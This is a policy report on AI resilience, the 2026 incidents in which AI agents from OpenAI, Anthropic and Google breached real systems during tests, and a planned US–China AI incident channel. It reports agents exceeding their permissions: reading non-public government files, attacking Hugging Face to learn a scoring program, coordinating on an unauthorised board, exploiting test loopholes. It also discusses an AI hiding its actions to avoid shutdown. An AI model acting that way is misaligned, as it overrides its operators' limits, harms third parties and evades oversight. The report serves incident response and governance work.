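Some protections work even when a patch is late. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password alone is not enough. Segmentation divides a network into parts with barriers between them, which can stop an intruder in a hospital's billing network from reaching its operating theatres. *Booba Ransomware Attack on Water Plant Reveals Monitoring Blind Spot* (Paganini, 2026) describes an attack with ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The attack spread from an American water plant to local government systems through a security gap between the two networks. A better barrier between them might have confined it to the plant.

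Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists associated with Princeton University, want to help places that attract little commercial investment. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they propose AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses. They also want rewards for finding flaws to cover more than technology companies' products. A government could pay a shared team to serve many small utilities, few of which could afford a full-time specialist.

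None of this needs a foreign government's permission, but it still depends on the people who write the software. For example, Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, an open-source program that encrypts communications on billions of devices, that could have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. A patch is a best-shot good, meaning that only one party has to produce it, but a government can't order a foreign volunteer to write one. It can offer to pay for the work or have its own programmers help.

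### Defences against biological attack

A biological attacker has to obtain materials and do laboratory work, which gives a government several chances to intervene. One of the earliest is the purchase of synthetic DNA, which companies manufacture to order. Companies that screen orders compare each requested sequence with known dangerous ones and check who the customer is. The US AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, calls for institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen.

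Domestic screening doesn't cover foreign suppliers. Suppose nine out of ten suppliers screen their orders. A buyer who picks one at random will probably face a check, but a buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid checks every time. The buyer could also do all the laboratory work abroad and bring in only the finished pathogen. Domestic screening is still useful against careless or badly informed attackers, and a refused order may give the police a lead. But without the cooperation of other countries, it can't stop attackers from using suppliers and laboratories abroad.

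Detection and treatment don't have this weakness, because they work wherever the disease was made. Laboratories can look for unusual genetic material in sewage, and hospitals can report patients with unfamiliar symptoms. Speed matters because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every five days, a country that detects the disease ten days earlier begins its response with a quarter as many infections.

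Protective equipment then slows the spread. If each infected person would normally infect three others, an outbreak shrinks only when precautions prevent more than two-thirds of those infections. Masks that prevent half of them cut the three to 1.5, so the outbreak still grows, but more slowly. That gives doctors time to use antibiotics or vaccines already in storage, if any of them work against the disease. A vaccine for a new virus may take a long time. The first Covid-19 vaccines were first authorised about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was exceptionally fast.

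A country may need foreign supplies as well as early warning, and other governments may keep scarce equipment for their own people, as many did with masks in 2020. A country can reduce this dependence by storing equipment in advance and keeping some factories able to make more.

The urgency of the danger depends partly on how much AI helps an attacker. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Such tests mostly examine the information a model can provide, which may not be enough to make someone competent in a laboratory.

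*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet. In the summer of 2025, both groups worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Only four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent), so the difference means very little.

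The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent with anything from AI slightly reducing a novice's chances to more than doubling them.

The result supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that practical skill and access to equipment are serious obstacles, and it is a reason to doubt that chatbots had made biological weapons easy to develop by 2025. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then, so it is a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do. It also doesn't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who already has the skills that the novices lacked.

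### When an emergency begins

Suppose an AI agent starts spreading through a hospital group's computers at two in the morning. The technician who notices it needs to know who is allowed to disconnect the computers, because doing so will also cut doctors off from patients' records. If nobody has decided this in advance, the agent may reach more hospitals while managers work out who has the authority.

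A good plan for a cyberattack specifies who is in charge and how staff should isolate infected machines while backup systems keep essential services running. Technicians can then rebuild damaged systems from stored copies of the data. At least one copy has to be offline, since an intruder who controls the network may be able to damage every copy connected to it.

Services also need to plan together. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports were ready to reopen fairly quickly, but flights were delayed because many employees couldn't get to work by road or rail. A hospital with its own generator may still have to close if its water supplier has no plan.

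The US AI Action Plan assigns specific AI tasks to existing agencies. Egan, Michaels and Withers describe two of the main ones in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security. Agencies are to add AI to CISA's playbooks, which set out step by step how the government responds to cyber incidents. The Department of Homeland Security is to create a centre through which operators of critical infrastructure can share warnings about AI threats.

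China's National Emergency Response Plan, revised in February 2025, covers emergencies of every kind and now names AI security alongside hazards such as epidemics and cyberattacks. It sorts emergencies into four levels of severity. Local governments respond first and higher authorities take charge of larger emergencies, all under the leadership of the Communist Party. The plan is clearer than the American one about who is in command, but less detailed about what agencies should do about AI. Egan and colleagues want the US government to name a lead agency for AI risks and agree on a definition of an AI incident, so that officials don't have to settle either during a crisis.

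Some of the practical work in the United States predates the Action Plan. In June and September 2024 a CISA group held two exercises in which participants talked through a simulated AI incident. The first included the FBI, the National Security Agency, companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft, and observers from four allied countries. In January 2025 CISA used what it had learned to publish a guide to sharing information about AI incidents.

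Other parts were less advanced. In November 2025 Egan and colleagues were still urging the government to set up the warning centre quickly. A law that protected companies when they shared information about cyber threats had lapsed on 30 September, and a month later Congress had still not renewed it. Without that protection, companies that fear lawsuits may share less information or share it later.

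CISA's emergency powers are limited too. In 2024 it ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect a vulnerable remote-access product within two days. The order didn't cover military or intelligence systems, and compliance was voluntary for private companies. In China, a national plan gives officials a chain of command and mentions AI, but that doesn't show that local officials have rehearsed for an AI incident or could reach an expert at night.

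### Who pays, and who else benefits

Spending on these defences is small compared with spending on AI. The contributions to resilience that Bengio and colleagues list include $50 million from OpenAI for AI education and community projects and $10 million from Anthropic for research on AI's economic effects. Most of that $60 million won't pay for hospital networks or vaccines. The UK AI Security Institute offered grants worth up to £4 million in total. By comparison, private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024, more than 500 times the two companies' combined contributions. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes that money will support.

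These figures probably exaggerate the gap. Governments already spend money on cybersecurity and public health that protects people against AI-related harm but isn't labelled AI resilience. AI investment is also a poor measure of how much a country should spend on resilience. A better measure is the harm that an extra dollar would prevent, but Bengio and colleagues found very little evidence about how well resilience measures work against AI risks. That is a reason for governments to test defences as they buy them, for instance by trying to break into a hospital's network, under controlled conditions, before and after the hospital improves it.

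There are still good reasons to expect too little spending. A developer bears only part of the harm its model causes, and a hospital that improves its security receives only part of the benefit. Governments can change these incentives by offering tax credits, making companies legally liable for damage, or promising in advance to buy a vaccine if someone develops it. Kapoor and Narayanan add that resilience is politically harder because it needs money from a legislature and work by many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order.

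Some defensive investments also help attackers. Security teams use Cobalt Strike, a program released in 2012, to simulate attacks on their own networks, but criminals have since used it against healthcare organisations. A joint effort to stop this abuse made real progress only in 2023.

Governments can favour tools that are less useful to attackers. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds military research, is paying for software that translates old programs from C into Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors and so leaves attackers fewer ways in. Stored masks and offline copies of data are also hard to turn into weapons. The choice is harder in biology. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found attackers already have the advantage there and that AI could increase it.

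### Whether resilience should come first

Kapoor and Narayanan believe resilience should be the main approach to catastrophic AI risk, a position they first set out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that attempts to keep dangerous AI out of circulation depend on a single barrier. If a cheaper training method or a foreign release breaks it, a country that relied on it has no other defence. Resilience spreads protection across hospitals, software companies and laboratories, so one failure does less damage.

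They support this with the history of computer security. For years, there have been freely available programs that find software flaws far faster than people can. Defenders learned to use them too, and had better access than attackers to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful and for a time teenagers could bring down major websites. They also accept that briefly holding back a new model can give defenders time to prepare. In terms of the exposure rule, they would use a modest head start but put most of the effort into shortening repair time.

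This is convincing for cyberattacks and outbreaks that leave a country able to respond. But a severe enough incident could disable the people and services meant to respond.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written in 2025 by a group of forecasters at the AI Futures Project, rejects the assumption that AI will keep resembling earlier technologies. The forecasters expected AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that present judgements about what it can't do would no longer apply. Backups and emergency plans assume that people can recognise an attack, disconnect the machines responsible and rebuild. A system much more capable than its operators might hide its actions until they could no longer disconnect it. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI's part in AI research to grow gradually. The forecasters agree that there may be no sudden jump, but say that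 gradual growth can still be extremely fast.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a disaster becomes permanent only if efforts to stop it fail and efforts to preserve or recover what is needed for a viable future also fail. Resilience can therefore reduce even extreme risks, because people who keep food, skills and independent communications have a better chance of recovery. But the same institutions often handle both prevention and recovery, so one event could disable both. Sienicki and Sienicki also describe people gradually handing decisions to AI until they can't take them back. An emergency plan might never be used in that case, because there would be no obvious emergency.

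Much depends on whether AI speeds up defence as much as attack. If models learn to write, test and install patches as quickly as they find flaws, repair times could fall to days and most exposure would disappear. But defenders would then rely on AI systems to protect almost everything, and losing control of those systems would make them a threat. To guard against this, a country would need to keep its own developers' systems under control and have some assurance that foreign developers were doing the same.

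## What the cross-border incidents of 2026 showed

Australia had no such assurance in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a government website. That year, AI agents from several American companies broke into other organisations' systems during testing or training. The companies did not intend these breaches. The Australian case is the best-documented cross-border breach, and it tests the safeguards of both the developer's country and the victim's.

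### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for it, runs a website of statistics on Medicare use. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened there from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare site. It also read parts of the site's internal program files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or passwords.

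The harm was modest, but the warning took almost three months to arrive. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "minor" for personal privacy but still serious, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the Medicare site | 0 |
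| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
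| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) puts the delay before OpenAI's email at 84 days, counting from 18 June, the date Albanese gave for the breach. The agent got in on 18 June US time, which was early morning on 19 June in eastern Australia. Measured in a single time zone, the delay was just under 83 days.

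For the first 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. Its staff found the breach while searching records of billions of test and training runs. They took another 29 days to tell the Australians. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had an easy opportunity to disclose the breach sooner. He met Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, on 1 September, according to HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, a Romanian account of the Guardian's reporting. Marles said Altman didn't mention the breach. The warning went instead to an inbox where the public can report security problems. Staff checked it once a day, and the email waited there for almost 36 hours.

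Some of the failures were Australia's own. The government's systems had not detected the intruder, and Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Services Australia took 12 days after the email arrived to contact OpenAI, a delay Australian officials could have shortened without help from any foreign government or company.

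### The hearing and the review

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, after Altman declined to appear. Kwon said the company had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. He said staff had chosen the inbox because they saw the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to tell.

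The hearing also produced evidence that the Medicare breach was one of several incidents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had affected at least five Australian sites, and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. OpenAI was still searching its records back to November 2025, so the count could rise. The Medicare breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

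Kwon said OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests, with an alarm if they misused the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he told the hearing this had allowed the company to warn the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. That breach had happened the week before the hearing. OpenAI's monitoring had worked, but its containment had failed again despite the extra precautions taken since June.

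On 10 November the federal government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by its own agencies. It agreed to consider making AI companies report misbehaving models by a deadline. It also agreed to explore protecting companies that promptly report incidents and near misses, since a company that expects punishment has a reason to stay quiet, and to explore a criminal offence for AI developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. The government plans to introduce a law in 2027.

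The government published the recommendations but not the findings, so outsiders can't tell which of its own safeguards the reviewers blamed. It is also uncertain whether OpenAI broke the law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says it did not, but the Associated Press report *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (ABC News, 2026) says this is unclear. According to HeadTopics, the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

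### The attack on Hugging Face

Australia learned of the Medicare breach because OpenAI found it while searching its older records. A separate attack on Hugging Face, another American company, had prompted the search. Hugging Face detected that attack and announced it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that a large group of its own agents had probably carried out the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July, and it moved to contain them. OpenAI published its findings in August in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

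On 26 August METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published its own investigation of the attack. OpenAI had been testing about 1,200 agents on cyber tasks. Although the agents were supposed to be isolated, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked rather than steal the answers. Its account is valuable because it comes from outside OpenAI, which is the source of nearly everything known about the first two months of the Medicare case.

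Both companies are American, so the attack raised no question of foreign cooperation, but it shows how much a victim's own detection can matter. Hugging Face announced the attack three days after it ended, and OpenAI identified the source four days later. In the Australian case, the victim noticed nothing, and the equivalent information took 83 days to arrive. The comparison is imperfect, because hundreds of agents attacking a company are easier to notice than one agent reading files on a statistics site.

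### Other breaches during tests

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency reported that these tests went back to April and that a harmful software package from one model, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. The public therefore learned of the earliest case at least three months late, although the victim may have known sooner. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

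Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies during a cyber test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a brief Ukrainian report. The report calls this the first known case of an AI leaving a controlled test and entering real systems, but Anthropic's earliest breach may have come before it.

A British experiment shows how a developer can observe this behaviour safely. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off, but entirely inside a simulation, so no outside organisation was harmed. The Next Web reported in September that the model attacked simulated targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3 percent. These rates don't indicate how often the public version would do this, since its safeguards are switched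 on.

| Incident in 2026 | Developer and victim | Who brought it to light | Time taken | What failed | What worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare site, June | OpenAI (US); Australian government | OpenAI | 83 days until the victim received a warning | Containment and monitoring at OpenAI, detection in Australia | OpenAI's search of old records |
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI (US); US company | Hugging Face | 3 days from the end of the attack to disclosure, 7 to identifying the source | Isolation of the agents | The victim's detection |
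| New South Wales, around the end of September | OpenAI (US); Australian state government | OpenAI | Warning within 48 hours | Containment | Real-time monitoring |
| Anthropic's tests, from April | Anthropic (US); three organisations | Anthropic | At least 3 months from the earliest breach to public disclosure | Set-up of the tests | Not established |
| Google's test, May | Google (US); three companies | Not established | Not established | Containment | Not established |
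| UK simulation | OpenAI's model, tested by a UK agency; no real victim | The testers | No warning needed | The model's restraint | Simulated targets |

### What rules at home could have changed

All the developers in the table are American, and the real breaches began in their own tests or training. The United States could therefore have required better containment in every case under its own authority. Such a rule would have to cover unreleased models.

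A law that only told companies to isolate their agents might have achieved little, because OpenAI was already trying to do so. Inspectors would need to check that the isolation works, for instance by testing whether a program inside can reach anything outside. The repeated failures at OpenAI suggest that regulators should also expect some escapes and require alarms that detect them.

A reporting deadline would have helped Australia less than one might expect. The table assumes that a rule had required OpenAI to warn the victim within a fixed time of discovering a breach, and that OpenAI discovered this one on 12 August. It compares California's 15-day limit and New York's 72-hour limit with real-time monitoring.

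| Rule | Days from the breach to the warning |
|---|---|
| No deadline, as happened | 83 |
| Warning within 15 days of discovery | 69 |
| Warning within 72 hours of discovery | 57 |
| Real-time monitoring, with a warning within 48 hours of the breach | 2 |

Even the 72-hour deadline leaves a delay of eight weeks, because it runs only from when the company notices. A deadline alone could also give a company a reason not to look. A government that wants early warnings therefore also has to require companies to monitor and to keep records they can search later. In the Hugging Face case, for example, OpenAI could not have reported its agents' part in the attack before 20 July, when it worked out that they were responsible.

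Who receives the report also matters. The California and New York laws require companies to report to state authorities, who would then have to pass the warning on to the Australian government. Those authorities might not have received a report at all, since a breach that exposed only statistics may not count as a critical safety incident. A rule written for Australia's benefit would require the developer to tell the victim directly.

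### What Australia could do for itself

The United States can adopt a containment rule alone, but Australia depends on the United States to adopt it because Australia has no direct control over tests in an American laboratory. At the time of the breach, Australia also relied on OpenAI to disclose it voluntarily. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies themselves decided whether to reveal such incidents.

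Australia can reduce that reliance by regulating access to its market. ABC News reports that the planned standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia and would require rapid notification. OpenAI has good reason to comply because it wants to do business there. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome mandatory reporting. Like the EU's rules, the standards would be much weaker against a developer that does no business in the country.

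Hardening protects Australia from those developers too, and repairing the flaw in the Medicare site in May would have kept this agent out. The long delay was more dangerous because the flaw was unrepaired. OpenAI found no sign that its agent had kept access to the site, but others could have used the flaw during the 12 weeks when OpenAI, the only company that had seen it used, said nothing.

Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that the time between the detection of a flaw and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics. If that is right, even the 36 hours that OpenAI's email went unread could be too long. The figure can't apply to every flaw, since nobody is known to have exploited this one again, but it is a good reason to have someone read security warnings at night.

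Better detection would have helped most, because it doesn't depend on the intruder's owner being honest or attentive. Hugging Face benefited from it in July, but a victim that detects an intruder may still not know who sent it. Only OpenAI had the records that could show whether the attack came from its agents, and it could also stop them. A country can therefore protect its own systems and still need a foreign developer's help to end an attack.

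### Why a US–China channel would not have helped

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September would not have covered the Medicare breach, because the developer was American and the victim Australian. It would have had no role in the Hugging Face attack either, since everyone involved was in one country.

A similar line between Washington and Canberra would probably have made little difference. The two governments are allies and had other ways to talk, and Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister nine days before the email. But the company that had the information had not yet decided to share it. Governments can share only what they know, so a line between them also needs domestic reporting rules.

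With such rules, a channel could be useful in a case like the Medicare one but with a Chinese victim. An American company might hesitate to email a Chinese ministry about a break-in, and the ministry might not believe the break-in was an accident. A US official who already had the company's report could pass it to a Chinese counterpart they knew.

None of the incidents above reached Chinese systems, as far as the published accounts show, and there is no confirmed report of a Chinese developer's agent accidentally breaking into a foreign organisation. Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its test environment, but its testers reported no outside victim. The Australian Signals Directorate said that hackers linked to China had targeted Australia or its allies, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*, but that was deliberate hacking by people rather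 than an accident.

The absence of a known case is weak evidence that none has happened. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by early October, and some could be Chinese. Companies also find incidents like these only if they search for them, so those that haven't searched have nothing to disclose. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that its search covered hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government sites.

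The known cases are also too few and too similar to show how often agents escape or how much damage they might do. They involve three American developers, two of which reported their own findings. The agents were mostly trying to complete a test or look up an answer, and they did limited harm. National measures could have prevented or shortened most of these incidents, but the same measures might not stop an agent that spread quickly or hid its activity. If a developer in China found evidence of such an agent in its records, it might tell only the Chinese government, and a foreign victim that had noticed nothing would have no way of finding out.

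## The US–China channel for AI incidents

A line between the two governments could close that gap. The Chinese government would pass on what the company had told it, and the US government would do the same when an American system threatened China. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up such a channel in September 2026, but by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would answer it or what would count as an incident.

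### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials had been discussing an emergency line for AI for almost three years. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping took up the idea near San Francisco in November 2023 and authorised talks, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. China's Foreign Ministry called the talks "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). It added that China had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry.

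Four people who attended gave a less positive account in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). A large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese officials treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and soon moved the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

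In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024). The agreement would still allow an AI system to give a commander a warning, perhaps a false one, that missiles were on their way, and the commander might have only minutes to decide.

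Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it showed little interest until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. After the Beijing summit in May, China announced a government dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected discussions on keeping powerful models away from non-state groups to start within four to eight weeks. They seem to have started later, because on 21 July, according to Asia Times (2026), Reuters was still describing the dialogue as planned.

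The agreement came during Xi's visit to Washington on 23–25 September. Each government described it in three sentences. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists it seventh of eight. The Korea Times quotes the American version.

| | White House | China's Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
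| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel covers | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

Trump wants all US documents to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the two names probably refer to the same technology. China has kept its own term, though a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said it "respects" the American one (Global Times, *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*). The difference could still cause trouble when officials decide what to report. An American might read "SI incidents" as covering only the most advanced systems, while a Chinese counterpart expects a warning about any AI system that does serious harm.

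China's text also mentions a planned memorandum between the two armed forces on crisis communication. Presumably, the militaries would use their own line if a navy drone strayed, and the AI channel would handle a company's escaped agent. Neither text explains what would happen if a military AI system got into civilian networks.

The two governments want different things from the wider dialogue. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In September he had also mentioned uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global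 governance*. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, wanted to go further and discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026).

Trump has little interest in that. He told reporters after the September summit that the United States was at least a year ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. An incident channel is one of the few things that fit both positions. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows, VOA reported.

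When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026) reports that Trump said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would oppose rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. Trump rejected global regulation of AI the same day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but a news summary site is weak evidence that the leaders settled on any particular rule.

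The other reported result concerns weapons. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should take part in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile would break the first rule but not the second. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The choice of rule will soon matter, because the US defence secretary announced plans in September for a command devoted to autonomous warfare.

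It is unclear whether officials held the exchange due in November. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not announced a separate date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They had also published nothing about the channel's staff, its threshold for an alert or what should happen after one. The governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. The Korea Times had read the September text that way, and Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue.

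But the presidents talked for only an hour, about subjects including trade and Taiwan, so they can't have worked out many procedures. The US–China Board of Trade has made more visible progress. Its officials held their first meeting by video on 13 November, and its agriculture working group was due to meet for the first time soon after, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

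Officials may have privately agreed on contacts and triggers. Governments keep most crisis communication secret, but AI companies would have to supply much of the information, so they at least would need to know what to report and to whom. The leaders' next chance to settle such questions is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they are expected to meet for the fourth time this year, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

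### How a warning would travel

Suppose a Chinese company is testing an AI agent that gets past its network restrictions and starts shutting down computers in American hospitals. The company has to notice before anyone can send a warning. If its monitoring is poor, the hospitals may find out first, and they may not know where the agent came from.

The company then has to tell its own government. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both countries would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on when to notify each other. A company with no duty to report might stay silent to protect its reputation, leaving its government with nothing to pass on. The channel's effect therefore depends on domestic safeguards in both countries, and the United States has no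 federal law that requires such reports.

Once officials know about an incident, they have to decide whether to warn the other side. Triolo thinks a likely trigger for a warning is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan instead expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. If the victim had been Chinese, the Medicare breach would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's.

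A low reporting threshold would give officials practice, but it could also produce more minor reports than they can handle. OpenAI alone had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents by early October. The governments could send routine written notices about small breaches and call only when people are in danger. Officials might still delay reporting an incident above the agreed threshold because it embarrasses them or an intelligence agency wants to study it first.

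The message then has to reach someone who is awake and can understand it. In the hospital case, the message should say when the agent escaped, how it gets into computers, whether it is still active and what the company is doing to stop it. A standard form in both languages would save time and prevent mistranslation. A warning sent to the wrong place can go unread for hours, as Australia's experience with a security inbox that staff checked once a day shows.

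American engineers will have questions, such as which software flaw the agent uses and how to recognise its traffic. Diplomats can't answer these, so each side needs technical staff on call, as Triolo suggests. The Chinese company may be reluctant to explain how its agent works. The Americans may also hold back, since a precise question can reveal how much they can see on Chinese networks.

The two countries do most of the containment work separately. The company shuts down the agent and any copies it can reach, while the hospitals disconnect machines and fix the flaw. The channel can't compel anyone to do this. If copies are running in other countries, the two governments may need help from people outside the channel.

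The two sides also have to establish that the incident is over. The Chinese side would say when it believes the agent has stopped, the Americans would check their own networks, and both would later share what they had learned about the cause. Otherwise, an American hospital that finds a leftover copy of the agent three weeks later may mistake it for a new attack.

An illustrative timetable shows how much the channel depends on the two domestic steps. In the slow case, the company takes as long as OpenAI did over the Medicare breach. In the fast case, it notices within two hours and reports within a day. A call on the existing US–China defence telephone line requires 48 hours' notice, and the timetable's figure of one hour for a new channel is an assumption.

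| Step | Slow company, defence line | Slow company, new channel | Fast company, defence line | Fast company, new channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company notices | 54 days | 54 days | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Company reports | 29 days | 29 days | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Government decides to warn | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Warning gets through | 48 hours | 1 hour | 48 hours | 1 hour |
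| Total | 85.5 days | 83.5 days | 86 hours | 39 hours |

The new channel saves 47 hours in both cases, which is about 2 percent of the delay when the company is slow and 55 percent when it is fast. A government that wants the channel to be useful should therefore spend much of its effort on domestic monitoring and reporting, which it can do without asking the other country.

### Proposals for the channel

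*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out the most detailed design. They wrote it after the May summit and call it provisional. Their channel would connect only the United States and China, because those two countries lead in frontier AI and a small group is easier to coordinate. It would be voluntary and would carry factual, technical information about incidents, not arguments over blame or AI policy.

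They define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system endangers life or property seriously enough to require an urgent, large-scale response. A gradual decline in a model's performance would not qualify, because it is not urgent. This definition is closer to Chan's threshold than to Triolo's, and it would probably exclude most of the known breaches of 2026.

Elmgren and Koh also want staff to use the channel regularly outside emergencies, so that it works when they need it. But if incidents above the threshold are rare, staff will have to exchange other things, such as test messages or reports of smaller accidents. The design has three tiers that govern when and how each side uses the channel. It draws on a distinction from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one.

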